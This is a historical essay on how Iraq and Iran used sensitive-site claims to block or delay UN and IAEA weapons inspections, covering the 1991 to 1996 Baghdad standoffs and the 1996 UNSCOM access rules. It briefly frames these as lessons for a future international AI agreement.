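# Sensitive-Site Claims and Blocked Weapons Inspections in Iraq and Iran, with Lessons for an AI Agreement

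## Inspectors' rights of access and what counts as a sensitive site

Arms inspectors are outside experts who enter a country to check that its government is keeping a promise not to make or hold certain weapons. They start from a list of places that the government has declared, and eventually they ask to see a place that is not on the list. Sometimes the government objects that the place is a palace, a ministry or a military laboratory, and that foreigners cannot enter it as they would an ordinary factory. A *sensitive site* is a place that the inspected state says needs special treatment for reasons of national security, sovereignty or dignity. Iraq made this claim many times between 1991 and 2003, and Iran has made it intermittently since 2004. An international agreement on AI would probably face the same claim, since some of the computers it covered would be in classified buildings.

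Three bodies carried out the inspections in these cases. UNSCOM, the United Nations Special Commission, searched Iraq from 1991 to 1998 for chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. UNMOVIC replaced it and inspected from November 2002 to March 2003. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which verifies that nuclear material stays in peaceful use, handled the nuclear inspections in Iraq and conducts all inspections in Iran. Inspectors who were refused entry could demand only what the source of their access rights allowed, and those sources were very different in Iraq and Iran.

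### Iraq: access as a term of the ceasefire

Iraq lost the war over Kuwait in early 1991 and had to accept inspection as part of the peace. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 687 (1991)*, adopted on 3 April, required Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons and every ballistic missile with a range above 150 kilometres, and not to acquire nuclear weapons. The Council acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which lets it bind a state without that state's consent. Iraq had fifteen days to declare what it held and where. UNSCOM and the IAEA would then carry out "immediate on-site inspection" of the declared places and any others that UNSCOM designated. The formal ceasefire took effect only when Iraq accepted these terms, and the ban on Iraqi exports, mainly oil, would end only when the Council agreed that Iraq had met its obligations. The resolution exempts no kind of building,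 but it does not specify what "immediate" means if guards refuse entry.

The Council closed that gap within months. According to a United Nations chronology of UNSCOM's work, Iraq accepted the ceasefire terms on 6 April, and by 28 June the Council was already deploring Iraq's refusal to let inspectors into a site. On 15 August it unanimously adopted *Resolution 707 (1991)*, which required Iraq to allow "immediate, unconditional and unrestricted access" to any areas, facilities, equipment, records and vehicles that the inspectors wished to see. Both sides would argue over that phrase for the next twelve years. The Council also told Iraq to stop hiding, moving or destroying anything connected with the banned programmes, and to produce whatever it had earlier withheld. The inclusion of records turned out to matter a good deal, because they are far easier to hide than factories.

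In *Resolution 715 (1991)*, of 11 October, the Council approved plans for long-term monitoring of Iraq after disarmament and confirmed that UNSCOM would go on choosing additional places to inspect. *Letter Dated 27 March 1999, from the Chairman of the Panels* (Amorim, 1999), the Brazilian ambassador's review of the inspections for the Council, described the right under these plans as full and free access at any time to all sites, people and information that might be necessary in the judgement of the inspectors. The last condition matters most, because a state that has no say in which sites are relevant cannot exempt its own. The Council's President had already told the press in September 1991 that UNSCOM was the sole judge of which documents, sites and materials were open to inspection.

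In the UN Security Council's *Provisional Verbatim Record of the Three Thousand and Twelfth Meeting* (1991), the Iraqi representative argued that the monitoring plan went well beyond Resolution 687, reached into civilian industry and medical research, and placed Iraq under a permanent trusteeship like that of a colonial High Commissioner. He compared the resolution to a mythical tree that kept sprouting new branches. The British ambassador, Sir David Hannay, replied that branches usually belong to their trees, and that the plan was strict because Iraq had spent months evading the original terms. Iraq declared the plans unlawful and did not accept Resolution 715 until 26 November 1993.

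The Iraqi representative asked how UNSCOM proposed to secure a site in Iraq, and whether it would come on tanks. He had a point, because the inspectors could not force their way in. Blix (2000), the Swedish diplomat who headed UNMOVIC, told trainee inspectors in a lecture, *The Role of International Monitoring, Inspection and Verification*, that inspectors were unarmed and that the Iraqi government controlled the territory and could deny or delay entry at any time. Even the strongest right of access the Council ever wrote therefore only gave inspectors good grounds to protest and to report non-cooperation to the Council.

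### Iran: access by agreement

Inspectors in Iran have narrower rights of access, which Iran accepted as a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The safeguards agreement, set out in the IAEA's *The Text of the Agreement Between Iran and the Agency* (1974), entered into force on 15 May 1974 and covers all nuclear material in Iran's peaceful activities. The state declares its material and the inspectors check the declaration, a system Blix likened to auditing a bank by checking the books and then the vault. On routine inspections, they have access only to the accounting records and to "strategic points" agreed in advance.

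The agreement protects Iran's secrets in several ways. The IAEA may request only the minimum information it needs, and it must protect any confidential information it learns. If Iran regards a plant's design as particularly sensitive, inspectors read the documents on Iranian premises and leave them there. Iran may also withdraw nuclear material for a military use that the treaty does not ban, under an arrangement that gives the IAEA no classified knowledge of the activity. Article 76 addresses sensitive-site claims fairly directly. If Iran concludes that unusual circumstances require extended limits on access, the two sides must promptly make arrangements that still let the IAEA do its job. The IAEA's Director General must report each arrangement to the Board of Governors, the 35-member body that decides on non-compliance. Iran can thus invoke the limits on its own judgement, but it must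 then negotiate how inspections will proceed and has no right to keep the inspectors out.

The IAEA may seek a *special inspection* of places outside its routine inspections when it considers the information it has, including Iran's own explanations, inadequate. This power is limited, because the agreement provides for consultations first and then for access to additional locations "in agreement with" Iran. If the two sides cannot agree, the Board may decide that an action is essential and urgent and call on Iran to take it without delay, whether or not a dispute is pending. If the Board finds that the IAEA cannot verify that no material has gone to weapons, it may also make the reports that the IAEA's Statute provides for. The Board reported Iran to the Security Council in 2006, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Investigations of Iran's Nuclear Activities*. These steps take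 time, and none of them physically gets inspectors into a site. Blix noted that the first information from any country strong enough to raise the question of undeclared material surfaced in 1992, in North Korea, and came partly from satellite images.

Annual IAEA inspections of Iraq's declared facilities left an extensive covert weapons programme virtually undetected, according to the Congressional Research Service (2017), which does research for the US Congress. In response, the Board approved a model text in May 1997 for a second, voluntary treaty, the Additional Protocol. According to the IAEA, states that adopt it declare much more about their nuclear activities and grant broader rights of access. During visits called *complementary access*, inspectors may go beyond the strategic points to check that a state has left nothing out of its declaration.

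Iran signed such a protocol and applied it provisionally for periods, without ratifying it. Press TV's *Iran, IAEA reach 'temporary bilateral technical understanding'* (2021), from Iran's state broadcaster, reported a joint statement under which Iran would stop applying the protocol on 23 February 2021 and deny the IAEA any access beyond the safeguards agreement. The date of a refusal therefore matters in Iran as it never did in Iraq. In 2020 the IAEA could ask to enter an undeclared building under the protocol, but a year later it had to rely on the 1974 agreement, with its slow reserve power.

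### Why inspectors cannot judge the claim from outside

Suppose that a government is designing a short-range missile in some building, a weapon that no resolution forbids it. Suppose that another government keeps the files of a banned programme in a building of the same kind. Both post a guard, both talk about sovereignty, and both would like the inspectors to come back tomorrow. From the road the two cases look alike. The honest government is in an awkward position, too, because the obvious way to prove its honesty is to open the room, and opening the room gives away the missile. (Whether a refusal is still evidence of guilt is a harder matter, in law and in logic.)

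The problem is worse when legitimate military secrets are closely connected to a violation, because a claim of secrecy can be accurate about part of a laboratory's work and still shield the rest from inspection. In 2015 Iran declined to discuss certain computer modelling with the IAEA, saying the work served conventional military purposes. The IAEA accepted that such modelling has conventional uses but still concluded, according to the Arms Control Association, that Iran had modelled a nuclear explosive device between 2005 and 2009.

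The interests behind such claims are often real. Someone who has walked through a president's residence knows the entrances, the guard posts and perhaps the room where the president sleeps, and any protective service would object to that. A state may also fear attack, and an inspector's photographs and coordinates would help anyone planning one. France, Britain and the United States bombed sites in southern Iraq in January 1993, during the years of inspections. Inspectors could also learn about Iraq's conventional weapons, a separate concern because the Council had let Iraq keep an army. Blix told his trainees not to seek information about conventional weapons unless it bore on the banned ones, and to keep confidential whatever they learned by accident.

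Inspections also raise concerns about espionage. UNSCOM had depended on a fairly small group of governments for its staff and equipment, and Blix thought this had damaged its standing as a body of the whole UN. He promised that UNMOVIC would do no electronic eavesdropping, whether or not the resolutions allowed it, though it would accept intelligence that governments offered. An inspected state has reason to worry about this arrangement, because it cannot see what information, if any, the inspectors pass back to those governments.

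UNSCOM and the IAEA always treated these concerns as more than pretexts. In a joint statement with Iraq in April 1994, they promised to use their rights in a way that respected Iraq's legitimate concerns about sovereignty, independence, security and dignity. In June 1996, UNSCOM set out procedures for entering sites that Iraq declared sensitive (the *1996 modalities*). As Blix summarized the resulting position, some sites could have special procedures, but there were no sanctuaries. If Iraq complained that an inspection offended its sovereignty, the Security Council would decide whether it had.

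### Protecting the secret and protecting the evidence

*Managed access* is the usual compromise. The host may cover equipment, log off computers or route inspectors away from secret items, provided that the inspectors can still find out what they came to learn. A tarpaulin over a missile casing does not stop them from checking whether anyone has handled uranium in the hall, but it does stop them from learning what warhead the casing was built to carry. Managed access can also reach places where inspectors have no routine rights. In January 2014 Iran let the IAEA into its Gchine uranium mine on these terms, although the 1974 agreement does not apply to material still in mining.

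The host controls the evidence while the two sides argue about the terms of access. A *site freeze* is meant to prevent *sanitisation*, the removal or alteration of evidence before inspectors arrive. It bans moving, altering or destroying anything at the site between the request for access and the inspection. Someone has to watch the site to check that the host complies, and the host may interfere. On 13 September 1997, an UNSCOM inspector in a helicopter tried to photograph vehicles moving without authorisation inside a site that Iraq had declared sensitive, and an Iraqi officer on board manhandled the inspector. Four days later, inspectors seeking access to a sensitive site filmed files being moved, documents being burned and ash being dumped into a nearby river.

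Some evidence survives this treatment. In *environmental sampling*, inspectors wipe surfaces or take soil to find microscopic particles that show past activity. Tariq Rauf, a former head of verification policy at the IAEA, described the routine in a post for the Arms Control Association. Inspectors wipe walls, floors, drains and machinery with small squares of sterile cloth, which come six to a kit. They fill several kits at each location and seal the bags on the spot. The IAEA's laboratory near Vienna replaces the labels with anonymous numbers, analyses one set itself and sends others to two or three laboratories picked at random from a network of eighteen in nine countries. All the results must match before the IAEA reports a finding. The instruments can detect billionths of a gram of nuclear material, and Rauf thought no state could be confident of erasing every trace from a place where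 it had used such material.

That is a strong claim, and the IAEA's work in Iran gives it some support. Samples from 2019 and 2020 indicated processed uranium at three undeclared locations, many years after the activities the IAEA was investigating. But the claim holds only for nuclear material, because a burned memorandum or a wiped hard disk leaves no particles that a mass spectrometer could detect.

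### Four ways a claim can work

In practice, calling a site "sensitive" can restrict inspections in several ways, some more damaging than others. The most direct is *full exclusion*. In September and October 1997, Iraq kept UNSCOM out of three places, saying they were presidential sites. Exclusion stops inspectors from finding out what is at a site, but nobody can mistake it for cooperation.

*Delay* is harder to handle, because a government can still say afterwards that it granted access everywhere. In March 1996 UNSCOM teams waited up to 17 hours before entering five sites, and 17 hours is ample time to empty an office. A delay does a great deal of harm if inspectors are looking for paper, less if they are looking for uranium dust, and very little if they are looking for a production line set in concrete.

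A state may instead accept the visit and set *limits on who enters or where they go*. Iran's safeguards agreement lets Iran object to a particular inspector. The IAEA must then propose someone else, and the Board takes up the matter if repeated refusals would impede inspections. Iraq went much further in October 1997, when it announced that it would no longer deal with UNSCOM's American personnel and told them to leave. Fear of spies can justify objecting to an individual inspector, but an inspectorate probably could not accept the exclusion of a whole nationality, because it could lose whatever expertise those inspectors bring.

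Last, the state may let the inspectors in but attach *conditions to what they do inside*. In November 1996 Iraq blocked UNSCOM from taking the remains of missile engines abroad for analysis, and gave way only in February 1997. Until then, UNSCOM could look at the engines but could not find out what it needed to know about them. The sampling arrangement for Parchin, an Iranian military complex, involved a different kind of condition. Under a draft that Fox News published, Iran would use its own authenticated equipment, and the IAEA would supply the containers and seals. Rauf defended having Iranian technicians wipe the surfaces while inspectors watched from close by, because an inspector's clothes can carry particles from a previous job in another country and contaminate the sample. His defence assumed that the IAEA supplied the cloths, saw every wipe and sealed the bags itself. If any of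 these safeguards is missing, the dust analysed at the laboratory in Vienna may have come from a different room.

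## Iraq's ministry buildings, 1991 and 1992

In the first fourteen months of inspections, UN teams went twice to government offices in Baghdad to look for weapons files. After a chase in June 1991, the inspectors stopped telling Iraq in advance where they were going. That September they got in without warning and, after four nights in a car park, left with the records of a nuclear weapons programme. In July 1992 they waited three weeks to enter the Ministry of Agriculture and found nothing they could use.

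### The convoy, June 1991

The first nuclear inspection, in May 1991, found mostly wreckage. Thorne, who had served on the IAEA Action Team that planned these inspections, reported in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (1992) that the Iraqis had stripped the bombed buildings at Tuwaitha, their main nuclear research centre, and had apparently scattered debris from elsewhere to cover their tracks. Reconnaissance photographs showed Iraqis digging up large discs near the site and taking them away as soon as the inspectors left.

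A second team arrived on 22 June to find the discs. David Kay, an American on the IAEA's staff who led the team soon afterwards, described the search to James Sutterlin in *Interview with David Kay* (2000). Washington would not let the team show Iraq the satellite photographs, so Iraqi officials could say they didn't know what the inspectors were talking about. The IAEA was also still giving at least a day's notice of each visit. When the team traced the discs to an army barracks at Abu Ghraib, Iraq kept it out for several days, and the equipment was gone by the time it got in. The UN Security Council's *Provisional Verbatim Record of the Two Thousand Nine Hundred and Ninety-Fifth Meeting* (1991) records the American delegate's complaint that the inspectors had at one point stepped aside to let heavy moving equipment into the site. The French ambassador said four days had been lost, in which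 Iraq could have eliminated any traces.

On 28 June Kay misled his escorts by saying that the team was going "toward" a base it had already visited. His driver then swung across the highway to a different camp, at Fallujah, and Kay demanded entry. The base commander refused but let inspectors climb a water tower inside the fence. Ninety seconds into their video, dust rises behind the camp, where lorries were leaving by a back exit. Other inspectors drove after the lorries and took photographs, and Iraqi personnel fired warning shots. Thorne estimated that the convoy had nearly a hundred heavy vehicles.

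The discs were magnets for calutrons, machines that enrich uranium by separating its isotopes in a magnetic field. On 7 July Iraq declared three methods of enrichment and nearly 400 tonnes of natural uranium that it had never reported to the IAEA. According to the United Nations chronology, it had also just conceded the inspectors' right to stop and search moving vehicles. Kay believed that the commander had not known the magnets were on his base, because the security forces had moved them in without telling him. An official who turns inspectors away may therefore sincerely believe that there is nothing to see.

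### The car park, September 1991

Kay also led the sixth nuclear inspection. His team of 44, including 27 Americans, was looking for documents on weapon design. Intelligence had pointed the IAEA to two buildings in central Baghdad that Iraq had secretly used for that work. Iraq had left many papers in both, which Thorne called a security lapse.

The team entered the first building early on Monday 23 September. The United Nations press release *Security Council Issues Statement Following Consultations on Iraqi Nuclear Weapons Inspection Question* (1991) reports that the inspectors found a large quantity of nuclear records and initially assessed that Iraq had been developing a weapon. An Iraqi liaison officer, acting on instructions, told them that they could not remove the papers, and the Iraqis blocked the exit. The Security Council demanded that Iraq let them leave with the documents. The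 Los Angeles Times (1991) reported that Iraqi officials handed over many of the papers during the night, but that the inspectors found important pieces missing.

On Tuesday the inspectors went to the second building and began copying what they found. Iraqi officials ordered them out and told them to surrender their film and videotape. They refused, and armed guards kept them in the car park. Thorne's chronology places the car park outside the headquarters of the weapons programme, known as Petrochemical 3. The Los Angeles Times' *U.N. Concedes Inspectors Relayed Iraqi Nuclear Data to Washington* (1991) says it belonged to the Iraq Atomic Energy Commission. Thorne is probably more reliable, having worked for the team that ran the inspections, but the programme and the commission may have shared the premises.

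In its *Letter dated 24 September 1991 from the Permanent Representative of Iraq* (1991), Iraq objected on privacy grounds, complaining that the team had exceeded its mandate by photocopying the personal files of industrial and metallurgical staff. This description of the files may well have been accurate. The papers that the team kept included payrolls and organisation charts, which Thorne used to show that the programme was large, well organised and well funded. A list of metallurgists and their salaries is a personnel record, but it can also be evidence of a bomb programme when a government denies having one. Resolution 707 did not exempt personal records.

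Iraq also said that the inspectors were a front for the United States and that a CIA agent led them. Kay denied any connection with the CIA, but the team had made the accusation easier to believe by telling the State Department what some of the documents contained. Inspectors gave these briefings by satellite telephone during the first two days in the car park. When UN officials in New York found out, they ordered the inspectors to stop. UNSCOM admitted the calls only after the standoff ended. Rolf Ekeus, the Swedish diplomat who headed UNSCOM, said that such briefings might be understandable in the circumstances but did not follow procedure.

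The Council's president demanded the team's release without conditions and with all the documents, according to the Washington Institute, and he warned that Council members might take enforcement action. On Friday 27 September Iraq gave way, as Stars and Stripes' *Iraq agrees to free observers* (1991) reported from an American official. There were conditions after all. The soldiers withdrew once Kay and Iraqi officials had signed an agreement on how to make an inventory, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iraq Ends Siege of U.N. Nuclear Arms Inspectors*. Iraq would receive photocopies of the papers, duplicates of the videocassettes and a list of what was on each roll of film. Kay expected to be back in the hotel by six in the morning. That makes four nights in the car park, from the 24th to the 28th. (Thorne's narrative gives three days and nights, but his own chronology has the longer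 dates.)

This was a small concession, though it may have helped the Iraqis somewhat. Kay told Sutterlin that they tended to admit only what they thought the inspectors already knew, and they could see from a full inventory how much that was.

The team brought out 25,000 pages, over 700 rolls of film and 19 hours of video, according to the Los Angeles Times. The most important item was a progress report on the design of an implosion bomb, in which explosives crush a core of nuclear material. Iraqi scientists had been developing a polonium-beryllium initiator, the component that supplies neutrons to start the chain reaction. They had also calculated how the materials in a simple implosion system would flow under pressure and had begun work on detonation and firing systems.

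In October Iraq gave the next inspection team its first written acknowledgement of weapons research. Ekeus (1991), in *Letter dated 4 December 1991 from the Executive Chairman*, called it incomplete. Iraq maintained that it had only done studies, in case its leaders ever decided to build a weapon. Ekeus thought that the captured papers and the test sites inspectors later visited contradicted this and pointed to a broad, well-funded programme. On 21 October Iraq also admitted that it had built a site called Al Atheer partly for the weapons work.

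### The Ministry of Agriculture, July 1992

By the following summer, UNSCOM had information it considered reliable that the Ministry of Agriculture held archives on banned weapons, chiefly ballistic missiles. Karen Jansen, a US Army major and specialist in chemical and biological weapons, brought a team to the building on Sunday 5 July. In the Los Angeles Times' *Secret Iraqi Arms Project Reported by U.N. Inspector* (1992), she said that within about 45 minutes the head of the Iraqi escort had handed over to his boss, who had then handed over to his own boss. Each told her that she would not get in and asked if she couldn't see from the sign that this was the Ministry of Agriculture.

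The official Iraqi News Agency made the same point in legal terms, saying that the ceasefire resolution "did not authorize inspection of government departments handling well-known civilian matters". The Christian Science Monitor's *UN Inspectors in Standoff at Iraq Ministry* (1992) reported that Iraq also called the attempted search "provocative and designed to humiliate the Iraqi government". The legal argument was weak because neither Resolution 687 nor Resolution 707 has an exception for civilian departments, although by early 1992 Iraq was rejecting any obligation under 707. Such an exception would also have been easy to abuse, because a government could have protected any file by moving it to an exempt ministry. Jansen said that inspectors had found weapons and production equipment in places from petrochemical plants to sugar factories, but never in a building labelled as a missile programme.

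On 6 July the Security Council's president declared the refusal a "material and unacceptable breach" of Resolution 687. In treaty law a material breach is a violation serious enough to let the other side suspend or end its own obligations. Since Resolution 687 contained the terms of the ceasefire, the president was hinting that the ceasefire itself was at risk. An UNSCOM envoy was in Baghdad by 10 July, a British minister told Parliament (Hansard, 1992).

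Jansen's team had parked its jeeps outside the building to keep watch. State television had spent weeks accusing Americans of bombing Iraqi wheat fields, and it now suggested that she wanted to find Iraq's grain stores to help the bombers. Jansen said that the government bused in crowds of women and children, sometimes 1,500 to 3,000 people, to harass the inspectors. She was more worried about the state security men carrying side arms than about the crowds.

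At the beginning of the third week Tariq Aziz, Iraq's deputy prime minister, told Ekeus that Iraq still refused to admit Jansen's team but would let in "experts from impartial countries", according to an AFP dispatch in The Independent's *Iraq offer on UN inspectors*. A few days later a man with a skewer attacked the inspectors outside the ministry while Iraqi guards stood by. UNSCOM then withdrew its watchers, after 18 days according to The Independent's *Iraqi attack leads to UN pull-back* and 17 according to Jansen's account. The White House said it was not ruling out military force. For most of the following week no inspector was watching the building.

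Ekeus and Iraq's UN ambassador, Abdul Amir Anbari, settled the dispute on Sunday 26 July, after four days of talks. The Los Angeles Times' *U.N.-Iraq Accord Ends Threat of Allied Strike* gives the terms:

- Six new inspectors, from Germany, Finland, Sweden, Switzerland and Russia, would enter the ministry and pick out the documents they wanted to examine.
- A group of weapons experts, apparently including two Americans, would review those documents at a second site.
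- Nobody would enter the minister's private office, because Iraq said that a search of it would be degrading and would violate national sovereignty.

President Bush said that Saddam Hussein had "caved in". The inspectors went in on Tuesday 28 July, with Ekeus present, and finished the next day. They found no evidence directly relating to weapons of mass destruction, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *UN Inspectors Come Up Empty* (1992), and Iraq's official press hailed a victory. Achim Biermann, the German who led the search, said that relevant material could have left the building beforehand. Jansen suspected that Iraq had removed papers naming the suppliers of its missile programme. UNSCOM concluded, according to the United Nations chronology, that the evidence from the ministry was "consistent with the removal of items" during the weeks when Iraq refused entry.

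### Why the search settled nothing

Suppose, using invented figures, that on 5 July UNSCOM was 75 per cent sure that the archive was in the ministry, and that an immediate search had a 90 per cent chance of finding it if it was there. A team that searched that afternoon and found nothing should have lowered its estimate to about 23 per cent. Finding nothing three weeks later was very weak evidence, because Iraq would almost certainly have moved the archive by then if it had been there. The inspectors should have expected to find nothing whether their information was right or wrong, so their estimate that the archive had been there on 5 July should have stayed at roughly 75 per cent, leaving aside whatever the refusal itself suggested.

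UNSCOM's finding about removal is weak evidence against Iraq. The chronology does not describe the underlying evidence, and "consistent with" means only that this evidence did not rule out removal. It would count against Iraq only if it were more likely to be found when officials had removed missile files than when they had not. An innocent ministry might also have removed confidential papers if it expected American officers to search its cabinets. Even proof that papers had been removed would not have shown what they contained.

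The vigil could not have closed this gap, even if it had lasted until the search. Iraq needed tank transporters to move the magnets out of Abu Ghraib during the delay there, and the inspectors caught up with the magnets within days. But an inspector sitting in a jeep cannot see a clerk carry out an invoice in a coat pocket or burn it in the basement. The inspectors succeeded in September 1991 because they already had the papers when the dispute began.

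### Whether the settlement set a precedent

Ekeus denied that he had conceded anything of substance. He said throughout that he and the Iraqis were discussing "modalities", meaning practical arrangements, and that no compromise was possible because the Council's resolutions were binding. The Christian Science Monitor's *An Airstrike Is Avoided, But Iraq Conflicts Loom Over Future UN Inspections* reported this, but judged that Iraq had won a concession on who took part. Ekeus was legally right, because an arrangement between him and an ambassador could not amend a Council resolution. The Council went on demanding unrestricted access in the same words for years.

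In practice, the terms are harder to defend. The change of nationalities was the easiest to justify, since German and Finnish experts could search an office well and the telephone calls from the car park had given Iraq some reason for suspicion. But it did little to keep the documents from Washington if two Americans were to read them at the second site. Exempting the minister's office was worse in principle, because one locked room can hold an archive. The exemption probably made no difference by 28 July, but if it had become a general rule, every ministry would have known where to put its files.

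Iraq may have learned more from the delay than from the terms. It had kept the inspectors out for three weeks and, as the Los Angeles Times pointed out at the time, had not yet faced military action over any of its confrontations since the war. But in January 1993 the Council again used the words "unacceptable and material breach", this time about Iraq's ban on UNSCOM's aircraft, and allied air raids followed within two weeks.

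Iraq tried the ministry argument again in March 1996, when it barred a team from a building in Baghdad that it said housed the Irrigation Ministry. This time the inspectors surrounded the building and got in after 18 hours, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. Views Iraqi Site After 2nd Standoff in 4 Days*. They searched for about seven hours and reported no relevant documents. The civilian label had delayed the inspection but did not exempt the building. Iraq objected to inspectors' nationality again, more harshly, in October 1997, when it demanded that UNSCOM's Americans leave. It might well have done so without the example of 1992, but UNSCOM had by then already changed a team once to suit Iraq.

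## The 1996 rules for inspecting sensitive sites in Iraq

In 1992, UNSCOM's inspectors were looking for weapons and documents. By March 1996, when they surrounded the Irrigation Ministry building, they were also investigating the people suspected of hiding them, many of whom worked for Iraq's security services. Iraq had a much stronger case for keeping foreigners out of a security service than out of the Ministry of Agriculture, and by June it was refusing entry outright. Ekeus responded with a set of rules for entering sensitive sites, known as the 1996 modalities. The two sides were still arguing about them during UNSCOM's last inspections in December 1998.

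### The chicken farm

On 8 August 1995 Lieutenant-General Hussein Kamel, who had run the state corporation that developed and made Iraq's banned weapons, left for Jordan. Twelve days later Iraqi officials handed UNSCOM a huge collection of weapons documents and materials at a chicken farm at Haidar. Iraq had hidden them since the autumn of 1991, according to UNSCOM's *Report of the Secretary-General on the activities of the Special Commission* (October 1996). Iraq also admitted that month that it had put biological agents into weapons, after years of denying it. These admissions embarrassed Ekeus, according to the US Department of Defense's *Why did UNSCOM Executive Director Ekeus agree to the sensitive site modalities*, an assessment declassified in 2011. UNSCOM had more or less concluded that Iraq was complying on everything except biological weapons.

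Iraq said that Kamel had organised the hiding alone, using two Special Republican Guard officers from his own protective unit, and that the government had learned of the farm from his girlfriend a day before the handover. In August 1996 Iraqi officials admitted that they had made up the girlfriend. The government had told its representative to mislead UNSCOM to head off an inquiry into the special security services. By then the farm's manager had said that he told the Special Security Organization about the boxes ten days before the handover, and Iraq had conceded that Special Republican Guard officers had collected and guarded the papers since September 1991.

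Ekeus said at a United Nations press briefing in June 1996 that the institutions managing the concealment were also responsible for protecting the head of state, his family and other leaders. An inspector looking for missile documents in their offices might well come across the plans for the president's protection. Iraq was right that these sites mattered to its security, whether or not they held anything banned.

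### From delay to refusal

UNSCOM sent its first team to look for the concealment system in March 1996. The team visited 14 sites in ten days, and Iraq delayed it at five of them. The waits were more than 17 hours, then 12 hours, then about three hours at each of two sites on the same day, then four hours, according to UNSCOM's April 1996 edition of the same report. During the first wait, Ekeus spoke repeatedly by telephone with Tariq Aziz and devised special procedures for that building. At the last site, the Iraqis gave way only when the inspectors made clear that they were ready to call off the inspection and leave.

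In June, Iraq went from delaying inspectors to refusing them entry. A team that was in Iraq from 10 to 16 June chose six sites, mostly connected with the Republican Guard and the Special Republican Guard, and Iraq kept it out of four. After the first two refusals, on 11 and 12 June, the Security Council held a formal meeting. According to the UN Security Council's *3672nd Meeting* (1996), the Russian and Italian delegates said that Iraq had never before refused inspectors outright. They seem to have overlooked Karen Jansen's team, which never got into the Ministry of Agriculture. The German delegate was more accurate in saying that what was new was Iraq's attempt to define a category of sites closed to all inspections. Unlike an objection to a single building, such a category could expand to cover more sites.

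All fifteen members voted for *Resolution 1060 (1996)* on 12 June. It called the refusals a clear violation of the earlier resolutions and demanded "immediate, unconditional and unrestricted access", a phrase the Council had used since 1991. The Russian delegate, Sergei Lavrov, said he was pleased that the Council had resisted the temptation to use threatening language. China voted in favour after the British and American sponsors accepted its amendments, and its delegate said all parties should respect Iraq's reasonable security concerns. Madeleine Albright, for the United States, called it "laughable" that unarmed inspections could threaten Iraq, though Iraq's worry was about what the inspectors might tell governments that could attack it. She added that if the refusals continued, the Council would have no choice but to find Iraq in material breach, a finding that had preceded air raids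 in January 1993.

Iraq defied the resolution the next day, 13 June, when it kept the team out of two military sites south-west of Baghdad from two in the afternoon. The chief inspector's report, which Ekeus (1996) forwarded to the Council in *Letter dated 11 July 1996 from the Executive Chairman*, covers the events of the following morning. An Iraqi pilot aboard the UN helicopter refused to let it fly over either site, and soldiers manned an anti-aircraft gun near one of them. The Iraqis first said that soldiers manned the guns 24 hours a day, later that it was a training exercise, and then that there was a security alert. In between, an Iraqi brigadier denied that anyone had manned the guns at all. The helicopter eventually spent more than two hours over the other site, but Iraq would not let the crew take pictures.

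### The joint statement of June 1996

*UN Security Council Presidential Statement on Iraq* (1996), issued on 14 June, condemned Iraq for denying the visits and trying to impose conditions on inspections. It asked Ekeus to go to Baghdad and secure access to every site. Aziz had written to Ekeus that same day with his own proposals. *Lettre datée du 24 juin 1996* (Ekeus, 1996) told the Council that when the two met on 19 June, Aziz said sovereignty and security had to be assured before anyone entered ministries, state security sites and some military installations. Aziz rejected the wording of Ekeus's first draft of a joint statement. Ekeus later explained that the Iraqis had been reluctant to endorse language that condemned their own government. The two men signed a revised version on 22 June.

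In the joint statement, Iraq promised UNSCOM and the IAEA immediate, unconditional and unrestricted access to all sites they wished to inspect. UNSCOM promised to operate with full respect for Iraq's legitimate security concerns. Ekeus told reporters that hiding banned items was not a legitimate concern. The statement does not define "legitimate" or name anyone to settle disputes about its meaning, which probably made it easier for both sides to sign.

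The detailed rules were separate from the statement. Ekeus told Aziz that he could meet Iraq's concerns by setting rules for inspecting a "very limited" number of sites, and Aziz welcomed the idea. Formally, then, the rules were instructions from UNSCOM's chairman to his inspectors about how to use a right that remained intact.

*UK Iraq strategy 1990 to 2000*, from Britain's public inquiry into the Iraq war (the Iraq Inquiry), quotes several people who saw the rules differently. Hans Blix wrote that the United States and some other Council members thought Ekeus had introduced a limit on inspection rights, and that the Iraqis certainly thought so too. Ekeus told the inquiry in 2011 that he had developed the rules with Aziz, which makes them sound much more like an agreement.

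### The rules, step by step

UNSCOM described the rules to the Council piecemeal, mostly when it was complaining that Iraq had broken them. The fullest official account is in UNSCOM's *Report of the Secretary-General on the activities of the Special Commission* (1997), and UNSCOM's *Letter dated 17 December 1997 from the Executive Chairman* (1997) adds some details. Together they give this procedure:

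1. An inspection team arrives, and Iraq declares the site sensitive. Iraq had told UNSCOM that such sites belonged to five bodies: the General Intelligence Service, the General Security Service, the Special Security Organization, the Special Republican Guard and the Republican Guard.
2. Iraq freezes all movement inside the site. UNSCOM watches the entrances and exits, and a helicopter watches from above.
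3. The team waits for a senior Iraqi official to arrive.
4. No more than four inspectors then go in.

The rules also provided for a review of how well they worked. UNSCOM's descriptions do not mention a maximum wait, a way for inspectors to contest Iraq's declaration, or what happened if the four inspectors found something relevant. In that case, it would have made sense to let in the rest of the team and end the site's special treatment, and UNSCOM's general right to examine and copy records presumably still applied. The only hint comes from the US Department of Defense, which reported Ekeus's claim that the modalities had given UNSCOM a new right to take samples of documents unrelated to banned weapons. If a guard said that a cabinet held only duty rosters, for example, an inspector could pull out a few papers to check.

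The site freeze was the best part of the rules. Resolution 707 already forbade Iraq to move or destroy anything connected with the banned programmes, but an inspector could prove a breach only by showing that the material was connected with them. Under a freeze, an inspector who films a clerk carrying files across the yard has recorded a violation even if the files are unrelated to the programmes. Such a rule would have strengthened UNSCOM's position at the Ministry of Agriculture, though it still would not have known what the papers were.

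But the freeze began before any inspector went in, so until then UNSCOM had to rely on Iraqi guards to enforce it against their own colleagues. Four people also cannot search a large building quickly. Suppose, with invented figures, that a headquarters has 200 rooms and that a pair of inspectors needs ten minutes for each. Two pairs would take almost 17 hours, while twenty pairs would take 100 minutes. Throughout the search, the freeze would have to hold in the rooms the inspectors had not yet reached.

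### The rules in use, 1996 and 1997

Ekeus told reporters after the talks, "I have full confidence that this will hold." The agreement held for 24 days, until Iraq stopped a team on the road to a site on 16 July 1996, saying that the route passed through "presidential areas". Iraq did the same on 18 July. The new procedure did not help, because it started at the site's gate and the team could not get that far. UNSCOM called off the mission on 19 July.

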